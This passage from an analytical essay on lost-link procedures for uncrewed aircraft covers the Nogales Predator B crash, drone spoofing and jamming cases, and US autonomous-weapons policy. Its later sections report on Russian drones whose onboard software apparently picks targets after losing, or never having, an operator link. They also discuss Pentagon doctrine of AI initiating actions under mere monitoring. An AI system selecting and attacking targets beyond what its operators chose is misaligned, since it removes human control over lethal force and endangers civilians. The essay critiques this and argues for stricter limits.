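The George Mason University project that MITRE sponsored in 2012 argued for standard lost-link procedures because they are predictable. With a single procedure, a controller would know what to expect from code 7400 alone, without first finding a document. A rule that controllers already know also works when nobody can reach them, whereas every method of delivering a procedure to them fails in that case.

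The argument against a single standard procedure is that aircraft and airspace differ too much. A Caravan with automatic landing equipment can fly an approach to a runway, but the Shadow's filed procedure is to stop its engine and open a parachute. The scope of RTCA's DO-400, the nearest thing to a US standard, reflects this difficulty. According to GlobalSpec's *Standardized Lost C2 Link Procedures for Uncrewed Aircraft Systems* (2023), it excludes uncrewed helicopters, powered-lift aircraft such as tiltrotors, small drones under Part 107, and emergencies.

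For routes, the Fort Worth simulation is the strongest evidence for the reply. One rule worked reasonably well from three directions and poorly from the fourth, and a local exception halved the number of conflicts. The Oakland case also supports the reply, since a standard instruction to fly the filed approach would have produced the same landing against the traffic. In both cases the aircraft did what controllers would have predicted, so predictability can't be the only aim.

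Experiments with controllers add support for standards, mainly for a standard way of telling controllers what the aircraft will do. In interviews before the terminal study, controllers cared more about knowing the procedure than about what it was. How much time a common procedure would save them depends on how they would otherwise get the route. If the pilot reads it over the radio, entering it into the computer takes a controller nearly four minutes on average, and a common procedure could remove most of that. If software delivers it, the same job takes about a minute, so having every aircraft follow the same procedure would save much less.

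Fern and colleagues' results are weak evidence for or against a single lost-link procedure. Controllers did not perform measurably worse when aircraft made a variety of unannounced manoeuvres, which counts against a single procedure, but these controllers were highly experienced in that airspace and had a pilot to talk to. Their preferences do suggest a principle that could apply to any aircraft, which is to change course as little and as late as possible.

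None of the four studies tested the situation in which a common procedure would matter most: a controller who sees 7400, has no route and can't reach the pilot. The nearest was the en route study, with waits of up to four minutes for a route that the controllers knew was coming. For this case a national default seems worth having even without direct evidence, because a controller with nothing else to go on could at least plan around it. Continuing on the filed route is the obvious candidate. Controllers ranked it the easiest lost-link case in both experiments that compared manoeuvres, and at Fort Worth the ordinary routes did about as well as the lost-link rule overall. (The ordinary route from Shreveport included extra points to imitate a controller's steering, so a real filed route might do worse.)

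Local exceptions could then go on the charts. Thompson and colleagues recommend a similar arrangement for airports, in which each may have its own lost-link procedure as long as it is consistent there and doesn't vary by carrier. A controller at Oakland would have to learn only one procedure, not a separate one for each cargo company.

Continuing by default makes sense only for aircraft that are flying to a destination. The operator of a patrol aircraft has to choose a separate lost-link route. A standard could still require the aircraft to send code 7400, wait a minimum time before turning, and turn at a named fix. It could also require the operator to file the route in a format the controller's computer can load.

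## Accidents in which the procedure did not save the aircraft

Controllers can clear a path for an aircraft that has lost its link, but the aircraft must still be able to fly it. Lost-link procedures are generally designed for aircraft on which everything except the link works. In several accidents, something else had already failed, but the crew had noticed only the lost link.

### Nogales: a camera lever that stopped the engine

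On 25 April 2006 a Predator B crashed near Nogales, Arizona, while patrolling the Mexican border for US Customs and Border Protection. The Predator B, also called the MQ-9, is a surveillance aircraft with one turboprop engine and a 66-foot wingspan. A pilot employed by its manufacturer, General Atomics, was flying it from a ground control station at Libby Army Airfield in Sierra Vista. The times and lever positions below come from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) *Brief of Accident* (2007).

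The station had two nearly identical consoles. The pilot normally flew from one while a Border Patrol agent worked the camera from the other. Each had a "condition lever", whose function depended on the console's role:

| Lever position | On the console flying the aircraft | On the console working the camera |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | Opens the fuel valve | Opens the camera's iris |
| Middle | Closes the fuel valve and stops the engine | Locks the iris |
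| Aft | Turns the propeller blades edge-on to the wind | Closes the iris |

The agent usually left the lever in the middle, so a pilot who took over that console without moving the lever would cut off the fuel. The checklist therefore required the pilot to match the levers on both consoles before switching. According to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007), a letter to Customs and Border Protection, a US Coast Guard crew had already shut down the engine of a similar aircraft this way in July 2004, but managed to restart it.

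The consoles often froze, so a switch between them was likely. The station's log recorded nine lockups in the three months before the accident, including two just before this flight. A technician dealt with those two by swapping the main processor cards between the consoles, which can simply move a fault to the backup console. Both consoles then connected, and the aircraft took off.

The accident pilot took over at 03:00. Soon afterwards a screen on his console went blank and came back with frozen data. He telephoned another pilot, his former instructor, and moved to the second console. He later told investigators that he had been in a hurry, hadn't used the checklist and hadn't matched the levers on the two consoles. Customs and Border Protection had agreed to let him fly only with an instructor in the station, but the instructor was in a hangar across the ramp.

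| Local time | Event |
|---|---|
| 03:32:57 | Control passes to the second console, with its lever in the middle position |
| 03:33:01 | An engine-out warning appears on the console |
| 03:35:03 | The station stops receiving data from the aircraft |
| 03:39:45 | The air traffic controller loses the transponder signal |
| 03:40 | The pilot reports a lost link to air traffic control |
| About 03:50 | The aircraft hits rising ground |

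The crew could probably still have saved the aircraft in the two minutes after the engine-out warning. The link was working, and recorded data later showed that the second console was too. The NTSB concluded that the pilot should have been able to restart the engine if he had quickly recognised the problem.

The console made that hard. Its upper display didn't show engine data, because a camera operator doesn't need it. The lower display listed several warnings without ranking them. The same alarm tone sounded for every fault, and when the technician heard it, he thought the aircraft had lost its satellite connection. The pilot could see that the aircraft was losing height but not why. According to the technician, the pilot said the second console had frozen too.

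They then shut down the station's radio terminal so that the aircraft would start its lost-link procedure. The pilot said this was his decision, while the technician recalled telling him it was necessary. The NTSB database entry reproduced in accidents.app's *Aviation Accident Summary CHI06MA121* attributes the shutdown to both men.

Switching off the link would have been sensible if both consoles really had frozen. The crew expected the aircraft to climb to 15,000 feet and fly a known course while they went to a mobile ground station, which had been running throughout the flight. But they could have used that link to reopen the fuel valve. With its engine stopped, the aircraft sank behind the terrain, where neither station could reach it by radio.

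The procedure assumed that the aircraft had engine power, which it didn't, and the crew started it because they had misdiagnosed the fault. The NTSB named the skipped checklist and the instructor's absence as the probable cause. Its statement of cause omits the decision to cut the link, but should have included it, because the crew could have reversed the fault while they still had the link.

The crew of the MQ-9A lost in May 2017 also switched off their uplink to start a stored route they thought they knew. Before switching off the uplink, a crew should check that the engine is running and that the aircraft is holding its altitude, and confirm which route and altitude it has stored. The Nogales crew still had the data for the first two checks, though their console displayed it badly.

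### The procedure on paper and the one on board

Even if the engine had kept running, the aircraft wouldn't have flown the procedure the crew had in mind, because its stored settings were out of date. With those settings, the software would have produced a different procedure from the one described in the FAA's permit for the flights.

| | FAA permit | Software and settings on board | What happened |
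|---|---|---|---|
| First move | Turn north to a lost-link location inside the reserved airspace | Fly 2.5 nautical miles on a heading of 260 degrees, roughly west | The aircraft began its stored route without engine power |
| Altitude | Stay at the last assigned altitude | Go to 9,000 feet | It descended until it hit the ground at about 3,800 feet |
| Waiting | Hold for 30 minutes, move to the next location towards Libby, and repeat | Continue after reaching the first waypoint and altitude, or after 30 minutes | It crashed about 15 minutes after the data stopped |
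| End | Enter the restricted airspace around Libby when permitted and proceed to the airfield | Fly the stored route until the link returns or the fuel runs out | It crashed within 100 yards of a house |

In the permit, the 30 minutes are the length of each hold, while in the software they limit how long the aircraft spends trying to reach its first waypoint and altitude. Neither version leads to a landing, because this aircraft couldn't land without a link.

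The stored altitude was a separate, serious mistake. A different pilot from the one flying at the time of the accident had set up the mission and entered 9,000 feet. That suited the area around take-off, but nobody increased it when the aircraft went on to patrol at 15,000 feet. The software would have made the aircraft climb first only if it was more than 200 feet below the stored altitude. Even with a working engine, the aircraft would have descended from 15,000 feet to 9,000, which is 5,000 feet below the floor of its reserved airspace.

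Descending would also have made the link harder to regain. The FAA had raised the operating altitude from 13,000 to 15,000 feet that month so that the aircraft could stay in the station's line of sight. With the setting left at 9,000 feet, a brief loss of the link could have started a descent that prolonged the loss.

One of the pilots had updated another part of the procedure during the flight by moving the first waypoint to the position of the second. Crews commonly adjusted the route this way as the aircraft moved, but the NTSB found that they didn't know what initial path the aircraft would follow or what a wrong altitude setting could do. A display that drew the lost-link path from the aircraft's current position, with altitudes, would have shown the mistake more clearly than a list of settings.

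The lost-link loop did not end in a landing, which could have put people at risk much later. A Predator B can stay up for more than 30 hours, and this one had been flying for 8 hours and 42 minutes when its engine stopped. If it had taken off with full tanks and its engine had kept running, it could have flown the loop for another 21 hours and then crashed wherever its fuel ran out. The contractor that designed the loop chose the waypoints from satellite pictures on a website, some of them one to three years old. Customs and Border Protection checked the waypoints on the same website, and neither organization used any other method to confirm that the waypoints avoided populated areas.

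### Backups that depended on the engine

With the engine stopped, the aircraft ran on its battery and began switching off equipment to save power. It switched off the transponder and the Iridium satellite system, which was its second means of control. The automatic ignition system depended on the satellite system, so it stopped working too.

Even a working satellite link might not have saved the aircraft, because it only let the crew set the altitude, airspeed and heading for the autopilot to hold, none of which opens a fuel valve. The second console's satellite function was also out of order before the flight. The aircraft had a backup link, a transponder and a way to restart its engine, but one wrong lever position disabled all of them.

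The aircraft could normally restart its own engine if the propeller slowed below 1,488 revolutions a minute. But this worked only with the condition lever in its running position, and the last command the aircraft had received was to close the valve. Like the manual altitude setting in NATO's messages, that command stayed in force after the link failed and the operator could no longer withdraw it.

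Letting the aircraft reopen the fuel valve by itself is risky because the pilot may have closed it for a good reason, such as an engine fire, and a restart could then destroy the aircraft. The valve's position doesn't show whether the pilot meant to close it. The designer could allow a restart only when there is no fire warning and the fuel was cut at the moment control changed consoles. This rule would have covered the Nogales accident, but someone would have had to think of that accident beforehand. It is simpler to prevent control from changing consoles while their levers are in different positions. General Atomics had proposed such a change by the time of the NTSB's letter, but the investigators had not received enough detail to judge it.

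### What controllers expected

Controllers at Albuquerque Center, who were responsible for the airspace, had seen this aircraft lose its link several times, and each time it had flown through a corridor north of Nogales at 15,000 feet and back to Libby. They expected the same this time. When the transponder signal disappeared, the controller radioed the pilot to reset it, then called again and got no answer. The pilot had telephoned the center's watch desk to report the lost link, but he didn't mention that the aircraft was descending.

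His report was true but misleading, because a controller who hears "lost link" expects the aircraft to fly its stored route, not to come down as it would after an engine failure. The Albuquerque controller blocked the airspace from 15,000 feet to the surface, which protected other traffic there. Declaring an emergency would also have alerted neighbouring facilities and pilots in the area, but nobody did so. Tucson's approach controllers blocked their airspace at 03:52, about two minutes after the crash.

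The permit required the pilot to report seven things immediately, including the aircraft's last position, its remaining fuel and its lost-link route. He and the controllers never discussed which route the aircraft would fly, and when they asked him where it was, he didn't know. Customs and Border Protection had also changed some of its lost-link routes without giving the new versions to air traffic control.

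Code 7400 didn't exist in 2006, and it would have helped little in this case. It indicates the state of the link but not of the engine, and a transponder without power can't send it. An operator who reports a lost link should therefore also report anything else known to be wrong, even if the cause is unclear. Here it would have been enough to say that the aircraft was losing height when the operator lost contact.

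### What the NTSB recommended

The NTSB issued 22 recommendations, 17 to Customs and Border Protection and five to the FAA. Three of those to Customs and Border Protection deal directly with lost links:

- Review how it designs lost-link routes, so that they limit the danger to people on the ground, give the best chance of regaining the link and, if the link never returns, can take the aircraft to a safe zone for a crash landing (A-07-72).
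- Train pilots in what the aircraft will do and where it will fly during a lost link (A-07-73).
- Develop a way to restart the engine during the lost-link procedure without a line-of-sight link, either automatically or by satellite (A-07-76).

The first procedure's two aims, regaining the radio link and protecting people on the ground, can conflict. The ground station was at an airfield in a town, so a route that brought the aircraft closer to the antenna could also bring it closer to people. Flying high helps with both aims because it extends the radio's line of sight and leaves more time to glide away from houses. Where the aims still conflict, it makes sense to put reception first at the start of the procedure and safety on the ground first later, when recovery has become unlikely.

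A safe zone also has to be within gliding distance of an aircraft whose engine has failed. Radar positions show that the Predator B crashed about 26 nautical miles from where it last reported its altitude. An aircraft like this one would probably come down before reaching a single zone at the end of its route, so a patrol along a 344-mile strip of border would need a series of such zones and a separate instruction to glide to the nearest one after an engine failure.

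The NTSB's restart recommendation offers two methods, suited to different failures. A satellite link leaves the decision to a pilot, who may know why the fuel is off, but it fails if the pilot has misunderstood the problem or can't use the ground equipment. An automatic restart needs no one on the ground, but it can undo a deliberate shutdown. Both methods need electrical power, so the NTSB also recommended that essential systems keep enough power after an engine failure (A-07-75).

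Two more recommendations concerned controllers. One was to keep the transponder working after an engine failure and show the pilot clearly if it stops (A-07-74). The other was to hold regular reviews at which pilots and controllers discuss lost-link routes face to face (A-07-77). The NTSB asked the FAA for similar measures, including a transponder powered from the emergency or battery supply, according to its *Brief of Aviation Accident* (2007). It also wanted controllers to handle uncrewed aircraft using the emergency procedures already established for piloted ones. That would have helped at Nogales even without better equipment, because the controllers regarded the situation as an emergency but never declared one.

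### A link that never returns, and software that ignores the route

The US Air Force lost an MQ-1 Predator on 14 January 2005 when the aircraft ran out of fuel without regaining its link. Waiting for the link helps only if it returns while the aircraft still has fuel.

A larger fuel tank would only postpone such a crash. Under the invented recovery figures used earlier to set the length of a hold, a link that has been lost for an hour will almost certainly not return, so the remaining fuel is better used to reach an empty area.

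In August 2010 a Fire Scout, an uncrewed Navy helicopter, lost its link during a flight in Maryland and flew towards Washington, into the restricted airspace around the capital. It had the power and fuel to fly home, but the Navy said a software fault had kept it from following its lost-link procedure. The operators regained the link and landed the helicopter safely.

This kind of fault is difficult for a crew to catch. Reading back the stored route doesn't reveal it, because the route can be correct while the program that should fly it is faulty. The crew also gets few chances to notice, because that part of the program runs only when the link is down. Controllers can't find the fault in their documents either, because the route shown there is also correct.

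### When a lost signal is the first explanation

The first explanation for a police drone accident in Taylor, Michigan, in July 2025 was signal loss. A later explanation was a communication fault involving the drone's battery. If the later explanation is right, the failed assumption was that the problem was a lost signal, and a lost-link procedure cannot repair a battery fault.

A power failure can easily be mistaken for a radio failure. A drone that loses electrical power also stops transmitting, so its operator's screen may look the same in either case. The link can also fail some time after the power problem begins. In the Poole accident, the police drone lost communication only after it had drifted out of sight with a battery disconnected. An operator who first noticed the problem at that point could have mistaken it for a radio failure.

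Good lost-link procedures make such mistakes more likely, in a sense, because they remove ordinary radio failures from the accident statistics. In a hypothetical fleet, 20 flights in a year lose only the radio link, and the procedure brings 19 of the aircraft home. Two other flights lose power, which also cuts off the radio, and both aircraft crash. Simple link failure then accounts for 20 of the 22 lost links, or 91%, but only one of the three crashes.

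The last data received before the link ended can help show whether only the radio failed or something else on the aircraft failed too. If only the radio failed, the final messages should show normal voltage, engine readings and altitude. At Nogales they included an engine-out warning two minutes before the link ended. A power failure can be too sudden to appear in this data, so investigators also need an onboard recorder that keeps running after the link and main power are lost.

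The cause of another Predator crash is unclear, even though the link fault is known. An MQ-1B supporting US operations in Afghanistan lost its downlink and did not return to base. Air Combat Command reported that searchers recovered the wreckage the next day, downwind of the aircraft's last reported position. Either something else also failed, or the lost-link procedure never started because the uplink still worked. The wreckage's location would be consistent with an aircraft that had stopped navigating, but a normal route could also have led in that direction.

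### The Triton's two codes

On 9 April 2026 the US Navy lost an MQ-4C Triton, a large surveillance aircraft that flies at over 50,000 feet. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Confirms MQ-4C Triton Crash* (2026) reports that it was returning from the Persian Gulf to its base in Sicily when it descended steeply and disappeared from flight-tracking websites. Breaking Defense reported that the Naval Safety Command's accident summary lists the loss as a Class A mishap, the most serious category, and omits the exact location for security reasons.

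The Triton sent code 7400, for a lost link, and later code 7700, for a general emergency, but accounts differ on how much later. On the day of the crash, The Aviationist's *MQ-4 Triton Disappears over Persian Gulf after Squawking Comms Link Loss* (2026) reported that the aircraft sent code 7400 shortly before it disappeared. CNN's later analysis of Flightradar24 data found about 70 minutes between the codes. The Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa quotes that analysis in *Американски дрон за 240 млн. долара се разби край Персийския залив*, and Liberal.gr's *CNN*, a Greek report, gives the same interval. The fact-checking site Misbar (2026) timed the start of code 7700 at 09:57 GMT and the end of the track at 10:12. If CNN's interval is right, the link failed at about 08:47.

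If CNN is right, the aircraft flew for more than an hour without its link before the emergency. The lost link alone would then be a poor explanation for the crash, because it is not obvious why an aircraft that had flown for 70 minutes without its operator would come down in the next 15. An attack, a separate technical failure or a fault in a later stage of the lost-link procedure could have caused the descent. A single fault could also have spread slowly, disabling the radio first and the engine or electrical system later. If only a few minutes separated the codes, a single sudden event is more plausible.

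The Triton's rate of descent is weak evidence of what happened. According to Misbar, the aircraft fell from 52,200 feet to 8,664 feet. If this took about 15 minutes, it averaged roughly 2,900 feet a minute. The Predator B at Nogales averaged around 660 feet a minute as it glided from about 15,000 feet. The aircraft and their altitudes were very different, but the Triton's descent looks too fast for an ordinary glide after an engine failure. It could have been a deliberate emergency descent or a loss of control.

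Either the aircraft or its operator could have changed the code to 7700, but the operator could have done so only if at least the uplink had come back. A transponder sends only one such code at a time, so 7700 replaced the earlier code. A controller who first noticed the aircraft at 10:00 would have seen the emergency code but no sign that the operator might be unable to command the aircraft.

Joe Buccino, a former communications director at US Central Command, thinks the Triton probably lost contact with its ground station. In Responsible Statecraft's *$240 million drone vanishes into thin air*, he argues against the theory that Iran deceived the aircraft with false signals, as some accounts say Iran did to capture an American RQ-170 in 2011. He thinks a deceived aircraft would probably have flown the wrong way and landed safely. This is one person's opinion, and lost contact would explain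 code 7400 better than it would explain the crash.

A week after the accident, the Navy was still investigating whether an attack or a technical fault was responsible, according to 24 Chasa. Until it publishes a cause, nobody can say whether the Triton's procedure failed or, if it did, which of its assumptions failed. Examining the wreck might settle this, but the Navy may have to clear mines before its ships can safely reach it, according to The Aviationist.

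## When an adversary cuts the link

Most of the lost links described so far had accidental causes, such as hills, radio reflections and frozen consoles. In a war, an enemy can cause one deliberately by jamming the control link with radio noise strong enough to drown out its signal. The enemy then chooses when the link drops and how long it stays down, and may know what the aircraft will do in response.

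The calculation of how long to wait relied on records of past outages, but records from friendly ground don't help to predict how long jamming will last. A jammer can keep transmitting for as long as the aircraft holds within its range. Regaining the link therefore depends more on where the aircraft is than on how long it has waited, so it should leave the jammed area first and hold somewhere else.

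A lost-link procedure also gives the enemy a limited form of control. The aircraft's timer runs the same way whether the signal is jammed or blocked by a hill. If the aircraft is set to return when it loses its link, anyone who breaks the link can make it fly home without forging a command. Under the ArduCopter procedure, which ends the mission after repeated losses, a few short bursts of jamming would be enough to end it, even if the link worked perfectly in between.

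Air traffic controllers value predictability, but an enemy can exploit it. An enemy can wait along a route that an aircraft always takes home, and a small drone that returns to its launch point may lead the enemy to its crew. Switching between several stored routes makes interception harder, but the operator must then tell friendly controllers privately which route applies. Code 7400 has a similar drawback. The Triton's code appeared in public flight-tracking data, so anyone watching could see that the aircraft had lost its link.

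### A correct route flown from a false position

A satellite navigation receiver works out its position from the arrival times of faint signals from several satellites. If an enemy jams those signals, the receiver cannot calculate a position, and the autopilot can detect that. Spoofing, which means transmitting imitation satellite signals, is more dangerous because the receiver keeps reporting a position that is wrong.

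Suppose false signals make an aircraft report its position as 10 km east of where it really is. The autopilot steers until the reported position matches the stored home point, which leaves the aircraft 10 km west of home. If the lost-link procedure ends in a landing, the aircraft lands there. The stored home point is correct, unlike the Vapor 55's, so checking it before the flight would not reveal the error.

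A second, independent source of position can expose the error. Inertial sensors measure the aircraft's own acceleration and rotation without an outside signal, although the resulting position estimate drifts as small errors add up. If the inertial estimate is good to 2 km and the satellite receiver disagrees with it by 10 km, something is wrong, and the lost-link procedure must already specify what the aircraft does next. PX4's last resort, landing or descending, is reasonable over farmland at home, but over hostile ground it lets the enemy take the aircraft.

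### How Iran obtained an RQ-170

In early December 2011 Iran obtained an RQ-170 Sentinel, a US stealth surveillance drone. An Iranian engineer, speaking anonymously, later described the capture to an American newspaper. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Did Iran hijack the 'beast'?*, the engineer said Iran overwhelmed the satellite navigation signal with one of its own, and the aircraft then landed as if it had reached home. *Iran Hijacked U.S. Drone?* (Goldsmith, 2011) adds, from the same interview, that Iran had first cut the aircraft's communication links.

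According to AVweb's *Iran*, the false coordinates were those of the aircraft's base in Afghanistan, and the Iranians didn't need to break the encryption on its controls. The account therefore depends on the aircraft having a stored instruction to return home and land by itself. Cutting the link would have triggered that procedure, and the false signals would have changed where the aircraft landed.

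US officials rejected all of this. One senior official called the claim "ludicrous", Fox News reported, and others insisted that neither weapons nor technology had brought the aircraft down. The US military blamed a malfunction, according to Silicon UK's *Iranians Claim Hack Brought Down US Drone Spy Plane*.

Outside experts mostly thought the method was possible but doubted the story. Several told The Christian Science Monitor that Iran would have had to overcome at least three major technical hurdles, and probably many more. The newspaper noted that none was impossible, but the experts questioned whether Iran had the skill. The UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Iran's Alleged Drone Hack* (2011) quotes WIRED's assessment that spoofing wasn't implausible but was much harder than Iran's boast suggested. *RQ-170 drone's ambush facts spilled by Iranian engineer* (Owano, 2011) describes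 people with knowledge of satellite navigation who considered it technically possible but wouldn't bet on it. Goldsmith also doubted the story.

Using false GPS signals to make the aircraft land in Iran would have been hard. The Aviationist's *Captured U.S. stealthy drone was hijacked exploiting GPS vulnerability* (2011) places the aircraft over Kashmar, about 225 km from the Afghan border, when Iran is said to have taken it. If it landed near there while its receiver reported a base in Afghanistan, the reported position was wrong by more than 225 km. An error growing by 10 metres per second would take over six hours to reach that size. A sudden jump would be much quicker, but an aircraft that compared its receiver with inertial sensors should have detected it. The ground would also have had to be flat and at about the height where the autopilot expected a runway.

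AVweb describes the aircraft as nearly undamaged, which fits a controlled landing better than a crash. But its condition doesn't show what controlled the landing, since an aircraft with a navigation fault could also have landed itself in the wrong place. No one has proven that Iran jammed the control link, that it falsified the aircraft's position, or that either caused the loss. Both governments had reasons to prefer their own version, since a successful hijacking would bring Iran prestige and expose an American weakness. The aircraft's records could settle the question, but if they survived, Iran has them.

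### Flying on without a link in Ukraine

A return procedure protects the aircraft, so it is of little use for a cheap drone built to explode on its target. Such a drone isn't meant to land, and flying it back armed would endanger its crew. It is also likely to lose its link just before it reaches its target, because jammers tend to be near the things worth protecting and because buildings and trees can block the signal as the drone descends.

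In an invented example, 60 of 100 attack drones lose their link on the final approach. Drones with a working link hit their target 70% of the time, and drones that steer themselves over the last stretch hit it 40% of the time. If the 60 break off, the other 40 score 28 hits. If the 60 continue, they add 24 hits, which nearly doubles the total to 52 even though their guidance is less accurate.

Both Russia and Ukraine have used guidance of this kind. *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary*, a report in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita, describes many systems in which the operator picks the target before software takes over the steering for the "last mile".

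Russia has also tried to do without the link. In June 2025 Ukrainian intelligence described the V2U, a Russian attack drone that can navigate while satellite signals are jammed by matching its camera's view against stored pictures of the terrain. It carries a Jetson Orin, a small commercial Nvidia computer for robotics. According to DroneXL's *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians* (2026), Russia spent several months using the V2U to test software that picks targets itself. In May 2026 it began test flights with the Molniya, a much cheaper drone that it builds in large numbers.

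On 3 July 2026 Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio specialist who advises Ukraine's defence minister, reported that a Molniya drone with no control antenna, only a camera and a computer, had struck a Ukrainian facility. Such a drone has no control link to jam, but its operators cannot call it off after launch. In effect, it flies a lost-link procedure from take-off to impact.

Radio silence may also help the attacker avoid detection. Zakharchenko (2026), in *AI-Controlled Russian Drones Spotted in Mass Use in Zaporizhzhia*, warns that ordinary drone detectors may not give early warning of the new Molniyas, probably because many detectors listen for radio transmissions. The headline's "mass use" is hard to reconcile with the later reports of test flights. Russia mass-produces the airframe, but that doesn't establish how many carry the software.

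There is less public detail on Ukraine's side. *Російський безпілотник зі штучним інтелектом убив трьох цивільних у Запоріжжі*, from the Ukrainian news site Главком, mentions that Ukraine is testing systems that find and track targets by themselves, for use against Russia's Shahed attack drones. Choosing a target in the air is a narrower task than choosing one in a city because there are fewer bystanders, though falling debris can still hit people on the ground.

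### The strike of 6 July 2026

Three days after Beskrestnov's report, a Russian drone dived towards a gas station in Zaporizhzhia, a Ukrainian city about 14 km from the front. It failed to get around a neighbouring building, hit the wall and exploded. A 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48 died.

The New York Times reported in August that the drone had selected its own target. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* relays the findings that operators sent the drone to that station and software selected the object to hit during the last part of the flight. The software had reportedly learned to recognise propane tanks. These conclusions come from Ukrainian officers, drone experts and the specialists who examined the wreckage.

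The strike and the deaths aren't in doubt. The claim about the software rests on three kinds of evidence of very different strength:

- Investigators found no antennas for remote control. This is good evidence that nobody was steering, but a drone flying to programmed coordinates wouldn't need antennas either, as Rzeczpospolita points out.
- They found Jetson Orin computers, and Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the hardware was its own. DroneXL argues that a drone on programmed coordinates would have no use for one. But the V2U used the same computer to navigate by pictures of the terrain, so its presence doesn't prove that a drone selects targets.
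- The data on the computer was unencrypted. Investigators said they could read terrain images and code listing the kinds of object that the system would attack. This is the best evidence by far.

Even the code shows only what the software could do, not what it did in that dive. The drone never reached a propane tank, so its final target is inferred from its training. Antena 3's *„Vom trăi într-un film «Terminator». Nu e o glumă*, a long Romanian version of the Times report, calls the tanks only the most likely target. The reports also leave some doubt about what was found in which wreck. DroneXL and Antena 3 describe computers in the wreckage of this attack and others, while The Insider refers to the wreckage of other Russian drones. The gas station proves little, because the city's acting mayor counted 54 drone hits on gas stations in the 24 days to 27 July.

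Rzeczpospolita reported that Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, said these would be the first documented civilian deaths from a Russian drone with such a system if the findings are confirmed. The Insider and DroneXL left out that condition, and Glavcom called the case confirmed. These outlets all rely on the Times for the central claim, so they don't independently confirm it. It is likely that nobody was steering the drone and that its software was searching for a target. An outside examination of the stored code would greatly strengthen the evidence for the rest of the claim.

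"Chose its own target" also needs a qualification, because people chose the gas station. If the software chose anything, it chose among the objects there.

### Directive 3000.09 on lost communications

US policy on such weapons is in Directive 3000.09, first issued in November 2012. The revised text, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect on 25 January 2023 and doesn't cover unarmed aircraft. Both versions distinguish semi-autonomous from autonomous weapons by who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only the individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator.

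A 2012 U.S. Department of Defense rule required designers to build semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms so that, when communications were degraded or lost, the weapons would engage only targets that "an authorized human operator" had already selected. An aircraft that lost its link could therefore still finish an attack that a person had ordered.

The 2023 text omits that sentence, but the definitions keep much of its effect. For example, suppose an operator selects a truck for attack and the link then fails.

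| What the aircraft does next | 2012 text | 2023 text |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks the selected truck | Allowed | Allowed |
| Attacks a truck in a particular convoy that the operator selected | Allowed, if the convoy counts as a specific target group | Allowed, because a particular formation is a specific target group |
| Finds the truck gone and attacks another | Forbidden for a semi-autonomous weapon | Counts as autonomous, so the design normally needs senior review |
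| Attacks any truck of one model in the area | Unclear, because the text didn't define the group | Counts as autonomous, because a model of truck isn't a specific group |

("Allowed" here means only that the lost link is no obstacle. The law of war and the rules of engagement still apply.)

Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the 2012 directive, considers the new definition of a specific target group the most significant clarification in the revision. Scharre (2023), in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, also notes new wording that requires review of any weapon with an autonomous mode. This includes a drone that obeys its operator until the link fails and then finds and attacks targets on its own. Two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff would normally have to approve such a drone before formal development, and a similar panel would have to approve it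 again before fielding. The deputy secretary can waive the review for urgent military need.

Deleting the 2012 sentence still removed a design requirement that a tester could check by cutting the link and watching what the weapon did. The 2023 definition depends on what the weapon "is intended to" do, which is harder to test. The old rule also explicitly covered the loss of the link, which is when a machine is most likely to exceed its orders. The Department would lose little by restoring it, since a weapon meant to select its own targets could still go to senior review.

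The 2023 text also applies to lost links indirectly, by requiring weapons to complete an engagement within a time and area consistent with the operator's intentions, or else stop or obtain further input from the operator. A weapon that cannot meet those limits must stop if the link is down, because it cannot receive input. Scharre points out that the 2012 text limited only time.

The directive also exempts some defensive weapons from senior review if an operator supervises them, and since 2023 that operator no longer has to be on site. By definition, operators of these weapons must be able to intervene even after a failure. Human Rights Watch (2023) notes that the list of possible causes of failure, carried over from 2012, includes degraded communications, jamming and spoofing. These passages suggest that a weapon nobody can stop once its link is jammed doesn't qualify as supervised. The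 directive doesn't say this explicitly, but it should, because remote supervision depends entirely on a link.

The policy may have changed again. *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered an update. Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a Spanish-language report on the Pentagon's targeting policy, gives the deadline as 90 days, which fell in early September. Anyone applying the 2023 directive should check whether a new text has replaced it.

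A separate targeting doctrine, which the Pentagon approved in April 2026, suggests where policy is heading. According to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, the doctrine foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It also says US forces may have to adopt completely autonomous systems, while acknowledging serious moral and legal dilemmas. A Pentagon official responded that the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets autonomously. In a jammed area, human monitoring is a weaker safeguard than human initiation, because a system that only needs monitoring can keep attacking after the link breaks, while one that needs a person to start each attack can't begin new ones.

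### Whether an armed aircraft should continue

The first military argument for continuing is that turning back would give the enemy a reason to jam. If every jammed aircraft turned back, a transmitter would protect a target about as well as a missile battery, at a fraction of the price. This is a good reason to let an aircraft complete an attack that its operator has already ordered, but a weaker one to let it look for new targets, because under the 2012 rule jamming would not protect a target that the operator had selected before the link failed.

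Defenders of continuation can also point out that nobody can recall an ordinary missile. The directive counts "fire and forget" homing munitions as semi-autonomous if operators use them in a way that makes it likely that only the selected targets are in view when the seeker switches on. The comparison works for short flights, but on longer ones the order is more likely to go out of date. Suppose that in each minute there is a 0.5% chance of something happening that would make the operator call off the attack, such as a bus stopping beside the target. The chance that the order is out of date is then 0.5% after one minute of silence and 26% after an hour. A procedure that allows continuation should therefore include an expiry time for the order, and a much shorter one where civilians move about.

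Turning back is also dangerous because an armed aircraft whose position is uncertain may come down among its own side's troops or on a town. Opponents of continuing the mission can argue for ending the flight over empty ground instead. That is the better choice when the aircraft can reliably identify such ground, but spoofing can disrupt this response as easily as a return.

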